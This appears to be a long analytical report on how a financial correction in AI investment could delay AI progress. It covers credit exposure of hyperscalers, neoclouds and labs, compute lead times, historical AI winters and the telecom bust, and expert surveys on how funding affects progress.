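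Less stable investors hold the riskier loans. According to the Fed, high-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (funds that lend to smaller firms) hold much of this debt. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Fed's report, notes that more money was leaving business development companies than entering them, and that funds were limiting withdrawals. Barr also warned that investors may sell more heavily in a downturn because it is hard to know who bears the losses. Slok's argument makes it likely that half-built projects with long-term loans will be finished, but it is less reassuring about new loans.

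### Hyperscalers, specialist clouds and AI labs

The hyperscalers are the safest of the three groups because they have income from their other businesses. IESE, a Spanish business school, notes that most of them have credit ratings from A to AA. Specialist cloud firms such as CoreWeave and Nebius, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips and have no comparable business to support them.

The neoclouds were struggling before the November sell-off. Higher US interest rates had limited their ability to raise money, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default then rose to a record. Microsoft was also tightening its oversight of some projects that Nebius and two similar firms, IREN and Nscale, were developing.

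These firms depend on leases from the hyperscalers as well as their own credit. A developer uses a hyperscaler's lease as security for a construction loan, which lets a weaker company borrow against a stronger company's credit. In a correction, a hyperscaler could therefore cut back by signing fewer leases without reducing its own capex, and developers who needed those leases would be unable to borrow. A forecaster who watched only the hyperscalers' capex could miss the start of the decline.

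If a neocloud failed, its chips would still work. Its creditors would want to rent them out, or would sell them to someone who did. The data centres the firm had planned would not be built, but most of those it was already running would stay in use.

AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on investors for money and on cloud companies for chips, and sometimes the same company is both investor and supplier. The ECB points out that chipmakers often finance their customers' purchases, which inflates the expected revenue of both the chipmaker and the cloud provider. Nvidia holds stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Nvidia's largest guarantee is worth up to $105 billion and covers a campus in Ohio if the tenant becomes insolvent or defaults.

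Such links could spread a lab's financial troubles to the companies that build its data centres. Part of the profit that Alphabet and Amazon reported came from marking up their stakes in Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's value would lower those profits without reducing the cash either company has to spend on chips, but both would lose some of that cash if Anthropic stopped paying its cloud bills.

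A correction would probably hurt independent labs before it hurt Google, because Google funds its research from the same business that builds its data centres. Even if OpenAI or Anthropic fell behind, progress at the frontier might not slow much at first, because Google could continue its work and hire from them. The slowdown would be greater if one of those labs had been well ahead of Google.

### Compute already on its way

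Epoch AI's lead times run from the plan to working capacity, and they depend on how much a lab is spending, because larger budgets run into slower constraints:

| Main constraint | Lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
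| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

These times are typical, but individual projects vary widely. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to take four to five years and finish in late 2029 or 2030.

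The same lead times apply before a cancelled investment reduces the supply of compute. If a company stopped ordering chips in December 2026, it would run short of new ones around the middle of 2027. If it stopped starting data centres, it would run short of space in 2028 or 2029. A chipmaker that cancelled a new factory would have fewer chips to sell from about 2031.

The shortest of these lags, the one for chips, may matter most. Companies order chips later than buildings, so a company desperate for cash could finish a building and leave it half empty. Hyperion's bondholders can't take back money they have already lent, but someone still has to pay for the chips for the later halls. Take-or-pay orders reduce this risk while they last.

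Even if new orders stopped completely, the world would end up with more compute than it has now, because chips already ordered would still arrive. Subhani reports Epoch AI's estimate that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that pace, existing orders would raise the stock to 1.8 times its present size if they covered the next six months, and to 3.3 times if they covered a year. The shortage would appear after those deliveries ended. Two years after the halt, the stock would be only 17% of what the old trend would have produced in the six-month case, and 30% in the one-year case.

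For perhaps a year after a crash, the release of better models would be weak evidence that the crash had done no harm, because developers would still be training on chips they ordered during the boom.

Because of this lag, one of Todd's readers became less worried about a loop in which lower investment weakens AI and weaker AI drives away more investors. But the lag would not prevent this loop if the compute already on order led to disappointing models.

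Lead times can also slow a recovery, so a short crash in AI funding could cause a longer shortage of compute if chipmakers cut back as well as AI companies. If developers start no data centres for a year and then resume at the old pace, openings are delayed by about a year. But if chipmakers have cancelled factories in the meantime, there will be too few chips when investors return, and making up the shortage will take several more years.

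### Slower growth without a crash

Larger projects take longer, so compute growth might slow even if investors stay confident. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Investors who fund the expansion in stages therefore wait longer each time for returns.

Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025. That stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year and would have reached $1 trillion around 2030. With the longer lead times, it reaches that level around 2035 because the extra waits accumulate, and its average growth rate falls from 120% a year to a little over 50%.

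The apparent effect of a correction depends heavily on the baseline. If a crash held the growth of OpenAI's compute to 50% a year, the trillion-dollar cluster would arrive about five years later than on the old trend, but at almost the same time as on Epoch AI's slower path. A forecaster who already assumes longer lead times and then adds the full five years for a crash counts the same slowdown twice.

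Epoch AI thinks the effect of the slower path could be smaller than its best guess, and lists ways to shorten the wait. Developers could apply for permits before they have funding, investors could learn to predict returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales, and a government could pay for an emergency programme. The hyperscalers' capex was still growing by up to 80% in 2026, so total spending had not yet slowed, but the effect should be strongest for the much larger projects of the late 2020s.

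A crash could add to the delay from lead times if it made investors more cautious about each stage. But the two delays could also overlap. For example, if a project is waiting for a power plant until 2029, a shortage of money in 2027 may not delay it any further.

### Research, customers and idle chips

A lab can lose research compute long before the world's supply of chips stops growing. The lab can cancel an experiment within days, but a data centre built to serve customers needs years of use to pay for itself.

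Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. About 60% of that went to research. If a lab with that budget had to cut its compute spending by 30% without reducing the compute that serves its customers, the whole $2 billion would come out of research compute, halving it. The formula for simulated compute cuts suggests that progress would then be about 1.7 times slower than if research compute were held constant.

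Long contracts might prevent such a fast cut. If the lab has promised to pay for its chips for the next three years, ending an experiment saves at most the cost of electricity. Unless it can rent the chips to someone else, it would do better to keep using them for research. So a solvent lab with long contracts may continue its research through a crash that would force a lab with short contracts to stop. The risk is that the lab can't afford the payments and fails altogether.

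Labs can also move chips from inference to research. If Anthropic had shifted a quarter of its 2025 inference spending to research, its research compute would have grown by 16%, equal to a little over two months of growth at 2.2-fold a year. Even if it had stopped serving customers altogether, it would have gained less than eight months, and it would have had no revenue from its models. The lab could lose less revenue by raising prices and keeping the customers who pay most, but moving chips to research can't replace years of missing compute growth.

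Moving compute from experiments to training does more for the next model, and Epoch AI expects it could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years. If final training runs start at 10% of research compute, their share at OpenAI in 2024, and total research compute grows 2.2-fold a year, fivefold growth raises training's share to 23% after one year and 52% after two. In the third year, training would need more than all of the research compute.

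A crash could make up for some of these losses by making compute cheaper. When companies have built too many data centres, they compete for tenants, and rents can fall towards the cost of running the chips. A lab whose budget had halved could rent as much compute as before if prices also halved, and 50% more if they fell by two thirds. Most of the losses would fall on the shareholders and lenders who had paid for the chips, and AI research might lose little.

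But this requires idle chips, and a fall in share prices doesn't create any. According to Subhani, analysts still thought in November 2026 that demand for compute exceeded supply. If higher interest rates caused a correction while customers kept buying AI services, the chips would stay in use, and rents might even rise as construction slowed. Compute would become cheap only if customer demand fell or several large labs failed.

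Compute would also stay cheap only briefly, because low rents discourage new data centres and the idle chips become outdated within a few years. A surviving lab could do well in the first two years after such a crash and then lack the new capacity it needed. Cheap compute therefore makes a crash less likely to delay an early milestone, but does little to protect a distant one.

### When permits are the limit

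Construction can also stop for reasons other than a lack of money. After the November 2026 midterm elections, analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible construction pauses put around 30% of the data-centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028 at risk. The 2028 date fits Epoch AI's lead times, since a large data centre opening that year has to be under way by about 2026.

If the United States lost that 30% and nothing replaced it, the delay would still be modest. Suppose its stock of AI compute would otherwise have grown 2.2-fold during 2028. With 30% less added, the stock would grow about 1.85-fold and end the year nearly three months behind. A pause lasting several years would cause a much longer delay, because it would slow growth every year.

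The risk that UBS described is political as well as financial. Voters objected to the strain that data centres put on power and water supplies, and one fund manager told Reuters that many planned sites still needed permits that would be hard to get. Cheaper credit would not solve this problem. A company could build in another state or country instead, but only if it still had enough money.

The two causes would also have opposite effects on the price of compute. Weak demand leaves chips idle and makes them cheaper to rent. A ban on building new data centres limits supply, so rents rise and a lab on a fixed budget can run fewer experiments. The hyperscalers that own the existing data centres would be better protected and could earn more from them, even if their share prices had fallen on news of the ban.

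## Earlier busts in technology and AI funding

The delays calculated so far are projections, and earlier busts offer more direct evidence. AI research lost funding in the 1970s and again after 1987, two periods now called AI winters. Telecom companies collapsed between 2000 and 2002, and technology shares fell in 2022 and again, briefly, in January 2025.

### The cuts of the 1970s

In the 1960s one US military agency, ARPA (later DARPA), paid for most American AI research. It funded a few university laboratories generously and asked for few specific results. The field's founders made large promises. Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1960 that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do every job in an organisation, as the historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM).

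Machine translation lost its funding first, after a US scientific panel reported in 1966 that it was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. Lighthill approved of factory automation and of computer models of the brain, but saw little value in trying to unite them in a general science of machine intelligence. In 1973, the council published his survey with replies from other scientists in a volume now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The government then stopped supporting AI at most British universities.

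The council had its own reasons for wanting cuts, although this looks like a case of poor progress leading to lower funding. Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that the council steered Lighthill before he began, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. According to Haigh, the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh.

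Politics also played a large part in the United States. During the Vietnam War, Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military use. DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute. But the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that DARPA's AI funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. Those laboratories mostly lost freedom, because they now had to write interim reports and show practical results.

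AI research as a whole kept growing after the Lighthill report. Membership in the Association for Computing Machinery's AI interest group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year, compared with about 19% a year in the four years before the report. Haigh concludes that the first AI winter never happened. Membership measures interest in the field, which could have grown while progress slowed. Researchers were also discovering that many of their central problems became explosively harder as they got bigger, and more funding would not have removed that obstacle.

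### The expert-systems bust

The second winter followed a commercial boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules written down from interviews with human specialists. The computer maker DEC used one called XCON to work out the parts needed for each customer's order, and said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. By 1985 companies were investing about $1 billion a year in AI, according to *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026). New firms sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI.

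The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987 because cheaper general-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could do the same work. An industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared within roughly a year. This part of the bust made computing cheaper for AI researchers.

The failure of expert systems was more serious. They gave unreliable answers outside their narrow subjects and could not learn, so people had to keep rewriting the rules. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, an expense few other companies could afford.

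Government funding fell later. The National Research Council's figures, in millions of dollars, include the Strategic Computing Program, which DARPA launched in 1983 with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years.

| US federal funding for AI | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, basic and applied | 106 | 157 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| DARPA, basic research only | 22 | 34 | 41 | 44 | 36 |

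In 1988, a year after the Lisp-machine market collapsed, total funding still rose by 7%, although DARPA's funding for basic research fell by 18%. DARPA had given up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987. Between 1991 and 1996, its information sciences budget, which included basic AI research, fell from $35 million to $22 million a year.

In this bust, disappointment clearly came before the cuts. At a conference in 1984, the computer scientist Drew McDermott described a possible "AI winter" in which the military projects failed, the start-ups closed and the money disappeared. A forecaster who had paid attention to such warnings would have learned little about AI from the funding cuts.

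Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the cuts made grants scarcer and left fewer places for doctoral students and young scientists. Attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s.

Yet several ideas behind modern AI spread during those years. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, the method still used to train neural networks. Judea Pearl's 1988 book gave AI researchers a systematic way to reason with probabilities. Bell Labs developed neural networks that could read handwritten digits, and by 1996 they were reading bank cheques.

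Haigh thinks that the loss of faith in the dominant methods made room for new ones. During the boom, the leading textbooks had left out neural networks or given them a couple of dismissive sentences. The bust may therefore have brought modern AI closer by ending a boom in the wrong technology. A crash today could help in the same way if current methods are a dead end, but if they are still working, it would take money away from the most promising approach.

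### Speech recognition through both winters

Speech recognition shows how a technology could keep advancing after its main sponsor left. In 1971, DARPA began a five-year programme with $3 million a year. By the end, one system from Carnegie Mellon had roughly met the original goals, but people disagreed about how to judge the tests, and DARPA cancelled the planned five-year follow-up. It did not fund speech recognition on a large scale again until 1984.

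IBM kept working on speech recognition. In the late 1970s James and Janet Baker, who had studied at Carnegie Mellon, built a program at IBM that could recognise continuous speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. It took a mainframe about an hour to decode one sentence. The Bakers moved to a subsidiary of the oil company Exxon, which soon abandoned the field too, so in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. The company survived its early years on custom projects, government contracts and simpler products. In 1997 it released a program for ordinary personal computers that recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

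A rough calculation suggests that hardware largely determined that date. If a sentence takes four seconds to say, a program that needs an hour to decode it must become 900 times faster to keep up. That is almost ten doublings, or about twenty years if computing power per dollar doubles every two years. Twenty years from the late 1970s is the late 1990s. The calculation leaves out better methods, the larger vocabulary and the move from mainframes to personal computers, but it suggests that DARPA's eight-year absence did not cause most of the wait.

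AI could make progress during the winters partly because businesses and households paid for better computers whatever happened to AI. Today AI companies are the main buyers of the most advanced chips, so an AI crash would also reduce the money available for developing new ones. Senator compares the $1 billion a year of the expert-systems boom with more than $252 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024, which is over 80 times as much even after adjusting for inflation. A bust today might slow the whole computer industry, which the 1980s bust was much too small to do.

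### The telecom and dot-com bust

Internet and telecom shares both crashed after March 2000, and the Nasdaq index had lost 78% of its value by October 2002. Much more of the physical investment was in telecom. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko told Transformer that dot-com companies had enormous valuations but built little, while telecom companies spent heavily on networks.

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond study, date the telecom boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They attribute both to changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. A 1996 law had increased competition in local telephone services just as fibre-optic cables and wireless networks were improving quickly. According to O'Trakoun (2025), in *Seeing Double*, inflation-adjusted US investment in communications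 equipment rose 37% between early 1995 and the third quarter of 1997. Investment in telecom structures was flat for most of the 1990s, then surged in 1999, just before the bust.

The companies had overestimated demand. They believed that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year, but Odlyzko found that it was only doubling. A network built for two years of growth at the expected rate could carry 100 times the initial traffic. After two years, traffic would be only four times as high, so 96% of the network would be idle. If traffic kept doubling every year, the network would take more than six and a half years in total to fill.

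With so much unused fibre, companies could not charge enough to repay their debts. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy in July 2002 with about $107 billion in assets, the largest bankruptcy in US history at the time. Shares in the fibre companies that survived fell by 90% or more.

*Imagine*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, dates the peak in US business investment to the end of 2000, about three quarters after share prices peaked. That lag is similar to the lead time for buying AI chips in bulk.

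Internet use kept growing through the dot-com bust, from roughly 400 million users worldwide in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. Advisor Perspectives' *The AI Bubble's Shaky Math* (2025) notes that US labour productivity grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, a period that includes the bust. That was roughly twice the rate of the previous two decades. O'Trakoun adds that demand eventually caught up with network capacity. During the November 2026 sell-off, Croucher (2026) used the same precedent in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* to argue that AI could thrive even if many of the companies financing it failed.

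### The market falls of 2022 and January 2025

In 2022 the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero to more than 4%, and the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, close to the bottom of the market. It had finished training GPT-4 in August, so the chips for both models were in place before most of the fall in share prices could affect chip supply. The models' success is therefore weak evidence that a crash does no harm.

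Spending over the following year is better evidence. O'Trakoun's figures, again adjusted for inflation, show that US investment in information-processing equipment and software hardly changed between the last quarter of 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, while investment in data centres, which AI needed, rose 32%. Microsoft also announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, when technology shares were still far below their peak.

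Forecasts then moved towards earlier dates. Epoch AI's update of October 2023, for example, brought its median for transformative AI forward by seven years.

The fall of January 2025 was much shorter. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a capable reasoning model that seemed cheap to build, and investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The shares passed their previous peak within about five months.

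AI companies increased their spending. Within two weeks of the fall, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta had announced plans to spend a total of about $320 billion in 2025, up from about $230 billion in 2024. They eventually spent about $410 billion. In O'Trakoun's data, data-centre investment grew 13% between the last quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2025.

AI progress did not slow either, since METR's time horizon grew faster in 2025 than in 2024. The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast for its coding milestone back by almost five years in December 2025, but mainly because it had changed its model.

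The DeepSeek results that caused Nvidia's shares to fall were a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. If a company can build a good model with less compute, more companies can afford to build one, and the largest companies can apply the same methods with more chips. Investors can therefore be right that Nvidia will earn less even if AI progress doesn't slow.

The two falls are good evidence that lower share prices alone need not reduce AI investment, but they show little about a crash in which lenders also withdraw and AI companies run out of money. Shares fell in 2022 because of interest rates and in 2025 because of a fear that lasted only months. The largest companies could also pay for their data centres from their own earnings, which Econbrowser gives as a reason the comparison with 2000 is imperfect.

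### Research budgets in recessions

Companies that can borrow protect their research better in a downturn. In *Credit Constraints and the Cyclicality of R&D Investment* (2012), Philippe Aghion and colleagues followed about 13,000 French firms from 1993 to 2004. Firms without credit constraints devoted a larger share of their investment to research when business was bad. In firms with tight credit, that share fell sharply in recessions and did not rise by as much when business recovered. This pattern appeared only in industries that rely heavily on outside finance or own few physical assets to offer as security.

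*Financing Innovation and Growth* (2009), by James Brown, Steven Fazzari and Bruce Petersen, found that cash flow and money from selling shares strongly affected research spending at young American high-tech companies but not at mature ones. The effect on young companies was large enough to explain most of the rise in US corporate research during the 1990s.

Google resembles the mature companies in these studies, while OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to the young ones. This fits the earlier expectation that a correction would hurt the independent labs first. The French result also suggests that companies don't make up for lost research after a recovery, which supports the threshold calculation's assumption that spending resumes its old growth rate after a freeze but never catches up with its old path.

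AI research could be easier to cut than the research in these studies. Companies have traditionally spent most of their research money on skilled staff, and they try to keep those staff through bad years because they take their knowledge with them when they leave. AI companies spend more on research compute than on research staff, and they can cancel experiments without dismissing anyone.

A crash would affect mature companies more if it caused a recession, because their advertising and retail income would fall too. The risk of such a recession is larger than in 2000. According to the Richmond Fed, AI investment already contributes more to US economic growth than the dot-com boom did, both in dollars and as a share of growth.

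### Fibre cables and AI chips

People often use the telecom bust to argue that an AI crash would leave useful equipment behind. Odlyzko finds the same pattern in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, which was even larger relative to the economy. Investors lost heavily, but nearly all of the new lines were used, because fares covered the running costs. AI chips would similarly stay in use after a crash as long as they earned more than they cost to run.

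Chips don't last as long as railways or fibre. Shane Greenstein of Harvard Business School told Transformer that AI data centres may have a useful life of only three to five years. If an industry built ten times as much capacity as it needed and demand doubled every year, demand would take 3.3 years to catch up. Fibre would still be almost as useful by then, and its ducts, which are expensive to dig, last for decades, but many of the chips would be nearly worn out or obsolete. If computing power per dollar improves by 30% a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a dollar spent on new chips would buy 2.9 times as much computing power after four years.

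A data centre's buildings and power connections are more like the ducts, and a company could fill them with new chips after a crash. It would still have to pay for the chips, which are usually the largest part of the cost.

Greenstein also objects that AI data centres are poorly suited to other kinds of computing and that many of them are far from their users. The first objection matters only if demand for AI itself collapses. Distance hardly matters for most AI services. As one reader pointed out, a signal takes less than a tenth of a second to travel from San Francisco to the US East Coast and back, while ChatGPT took about half a second to begin an answer.

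The economist Carlota Perez argues that AI data centres aren't infrastructure. Railways and the internet opened new markets to everyone, but she compares data centres to expensive steel plants because they produce something to sell. For AI timelines, this distinction matters less than whether researchers can still use the chips after a bust.

The telecom bust is good evidence that AI would keep spreading after a crash, but much weaker evidence that transformative AI would arrive on time. After 2002, more households could join the internet using fibre that bankrupt companies had already laid. Companies could likewise keep adopting existing AI models after a crash, using chips already in place. A fixed stock of chips could support years of growth in the use of AI, but progress at the frontier could slow because it needs growing compute.

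## What researchers and forecasters say about funding

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked AI researchers how much less progress their field would have made with half as much money. The median answer was 40% less in 2016 and 35% less in 2022. These are opinions about the past, and using them to estimate the effect of a crash requires several more assumptions. Forecasters who have written specifically about an AI crash expect effects ranging from modest to large, partly because they have different crashes in mind.

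### Half the money for ten years

The question about funding comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds all included it. Her team invites people who have recently published at leading AI conferences to take part.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) has the fullest wording of the funding question. Participants imagined that university and company labs had received only half of their actual funding over the previous decade, for example $10 million a year instead of $20 million. They then estimated the percentage by which this would have reduced progress in AI capabilities.

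In other parts of the question, participants imagined half as much researcher effort, work on training data, or progress in algorithms. In the hardware part, they imagined that computing costs had fallen fivefold instead of the actual 20-fold. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated all five parts.

| What participants reduced | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
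|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |
| Fall in hardware costs | 50% | 60% |

The 2016 figures come from small groups. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, took part. Only some of them received this question, each saw three of its five parts, chosen at random, and 68 answered the part about funding. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, chance could have moved the median by about 7 points in either direction. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, a response rate of 17%, but they also answered random subsets of the questions. The drop from 40% to 35% is therefore no evidence that researchers changed their minds about funding.

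The 2023 round was much larger, with 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, or 15% (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Its results on funding appear only as a chart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a slower fall in hardware costs again had the largest estimated effect. Researcher effort and algorithms had the smallest, so funding ranked in between.

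Opinions on every input varied widely. In the 2025 journal version of the same paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues add that surprisingly many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question. The 2016 question also included example answers, which were 20% for funding and both 75% and 20% for hardware. Participants who were unsure may have stayed close to those numbers, which would exaggerate the gap between hardware and funding.

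### From the past decade to a crash

If halving funding cuts progress by 35% to 40%, AI advances 1.5 to 1.7 times more slowly. The formula for simulated compute cuts gave almost the same figure, a 1.7-fold slowdown when research compute is halved. The agreement is reassuring but not very strong evidence, because one of the formula's main inputs also came from a poll of AI researchers.

The survey answers imply that a crash that halved funding for two years would cause a delay of eight to ten months. If funding stayed at half its former path permanently, progress that would have taken five years would take about eight.

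Those delays are longer than the simpler models would give. If funding had doubled every two years during the decade in question, a field with half the money would always have been two years behind, so it would have lost about a fifth of the decade's progress. The median respondent expected to lose almost twice as much. Researchers may believe that a field with less money also attracts fewer people and falls further behind each year. They may just as well have made a rough proportional guess that halving the money would remove somewhat less than half the progress.

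A similar check works for the hardware answers. If costs fell fivefold instead of 20-fold, computing power per dollar would go through 46% fewer doublings. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, progress would then slow by at most 46%, and by less if rising budgets supplied part of the growth in compute. The median answers, 50% and 60%, are higher. So AI researchers seem to think compute growth matters at least as much as it does in the growth model, unless the 75% example pulled their answers up.

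A halving would also be a fairly mild crash. Hyperscaler capex has been growing about 70% a year. If it stopped growing, it would fall to half its previous trend within 16 months and to a fifth within three years, even if no company cut its budget.

The survey varies one input at a time, whereas a crash would reduce funding, hiring and compute together. Multiplying the separate answers would overstate the damage, because money pays for researchers, data and chips, so the same loss would be counted several times. In principle, the answer about funding already covers everything that money buys. But in 2022 the median estimated loss was 35% for halved funding and 50% for halved work on data. If halving funding also halved work on data, it would cause at least as large a loss as halving the data work alone. Respondents may have assumed that a lab with less money would protect its data work, or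 they may have considered each change in isolation.

Funding also paid for different things in the decades that respondents had in mind than it does now. Of the 2016 respondents, 82% worked in universities, where a smaller budget mostly means fewer students and staff. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which was 250 times the whole budget of the survey's example lab. At a company like that, a funding cut mostly means fewer chips, so the effect of a cut today may be closer to respondents' answers about hardware than to their answers about funding.

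The people who know those companies best were less likely to reply. When Grace and her colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023, industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In *FAQ*, Grace defends the survey against several other charges of bias. Participants answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw, and a similarly large survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%. The results are therefore a fair guide to what published AI researchers think, but they don't show that academics know how OpenAI or Google would divide a smaller budget.

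### Forecast dates that assume no disruption

Participants in the same surveys estimate when AI will reach "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast in 2023 gave this a 50% chance by 2047. But participants are told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the wording leaves unclear whether a severe crash would count. The 2047 date is therefore closer to a forecast that assumes no crash than to one that allows for the risk, so someone who starts from it can add a delay for a crash without double-counting the risk.

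Other participants answered a question about the full automation of labour that did not include that assumption. Their combined forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later than the first group's, although the two milestones are nearly the same. Grace and colleagues say that some of the gap may come from participants who considered a major disruption because the question allowed it, but they also list other possible causes, such as the questions about particular jobs that came first. The gap is far too large for fear of a financial crash to explain much of it.

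Small changes in wording also changed the answers. Half of the participants named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The median was 17 years away in the first group and 34 in the second. Most estimates of the delay from a crash are much shorter than that difference. To measure the effect of a crash, a survey would have to ask each person for a date with a crash and a date without one, because comparing different groups would mostly pick up noise.

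The timing of the surveys offers a weak test of whether researchers react to markets. The 2022 survey ran from June to August, during a slump in technology shares, and its forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. By October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the forecast was 13 years earlier than in 2022. There was no 2021 survey for comparison, so the slump may have had some effect, but new AI systems clearly changed opinion far more.

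In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. If they are right, a crash would probably delay AGI less than if scaling were enough, because finding the missing idea may not require a larger data centre. A crash could even help by moving researchers to other approaches, as the expert-systems bust did, but it could also cut funding for those approaches.

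Experts can doubt that present methods will lead to AGI and still think that compute speeds up research. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of the experts surveyed thought that unlimited computing power would at least double the rate of progress. Faster progress with present methods might still fall short of AGI.

### Panels, tournaments and conditional questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the Forecasting Research Institute's more regular survey. The institute, which also organised the 2022 tournament, asks computer scientists, economists and technologists for numerical forecasts every month, and also surveys superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth round, which covered AGI timelines and METR's time horizon. For the first time, the institute also repeated a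 question from the opening round in summer 2025.

The eighth round's results came out in June 2026, before the autumn sell-off, so they provide a baseline for later rounds. If the same people answered the same questions after the sell-off and gave later dates, the change would be a rough measure of how much the sell-off affected their forecasts. It would also reflect everything else that happened in those months, including new models that might have pushed the dates earlier.

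Even a well-organised panel's results can be misread. In 2025, the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had come closest to a "rapid" scenario. This figure is a prediction of the panel's future opinions, though people initially read it as a 23% chance of rapid progress. An expert could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect about a quarter of the panel to disagree.

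A conditional question, about the probability of a milestone if some other event happens first, would be more useful here. METR (2025) tried this method on AI research with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would be affected, under several hypothetical conditions. Eighteen people are too few to represent expert opinion, but the pilot shows how researchers could collect forecasts conditional on a crash. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 did not include a question about when milestones would arrive if there were a crash.

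Conditional answers would also show how much crash risk forecasters have already included in their ordinary forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030, puts the chance of a crash before then at 20%, and would lower her AGI forecast to 35% if one happened. Her forecast for a world without a crash must then be about 54% (0.2 × 35% + 0.8 × 54% ≈ 50%). A crash should lower her forecast by 15 points, and each year without one should raise it a little. If she had never considered a crash, her 50% would be a forecast for a world without one, and she should lower it now.

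The question would also have to name the cause of the crash, or the answers would combine the effects of lost money and bad news about AI. Asking separately about a crash caused by interest rates and one caused by weak AI models would help separate these effects. The difference between the two predicted delays would estimate how much of the delay comes from the news.

### The record of forecasts about money

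Forecasters would have to predict spending as well as capability, and their record on spending is poor. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament expected far too little growth in training costs, and Hadshar shows that the AI experts did little better, with a range of 5.7% to 19.5% growth a year. Even at 19.5%, the cost of a training run would rise from $60 million in 2024 to $6 billion only in 2050.

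The experts in *Forecasting Transformative AI* made the opposite mistake a few years earlier and overestimated how fast compute would grow. OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than tenfold a year. The experts' median forecast was a more than 75% chance that this trend would last another ten years. Training compute has since grown around fivefold a year.

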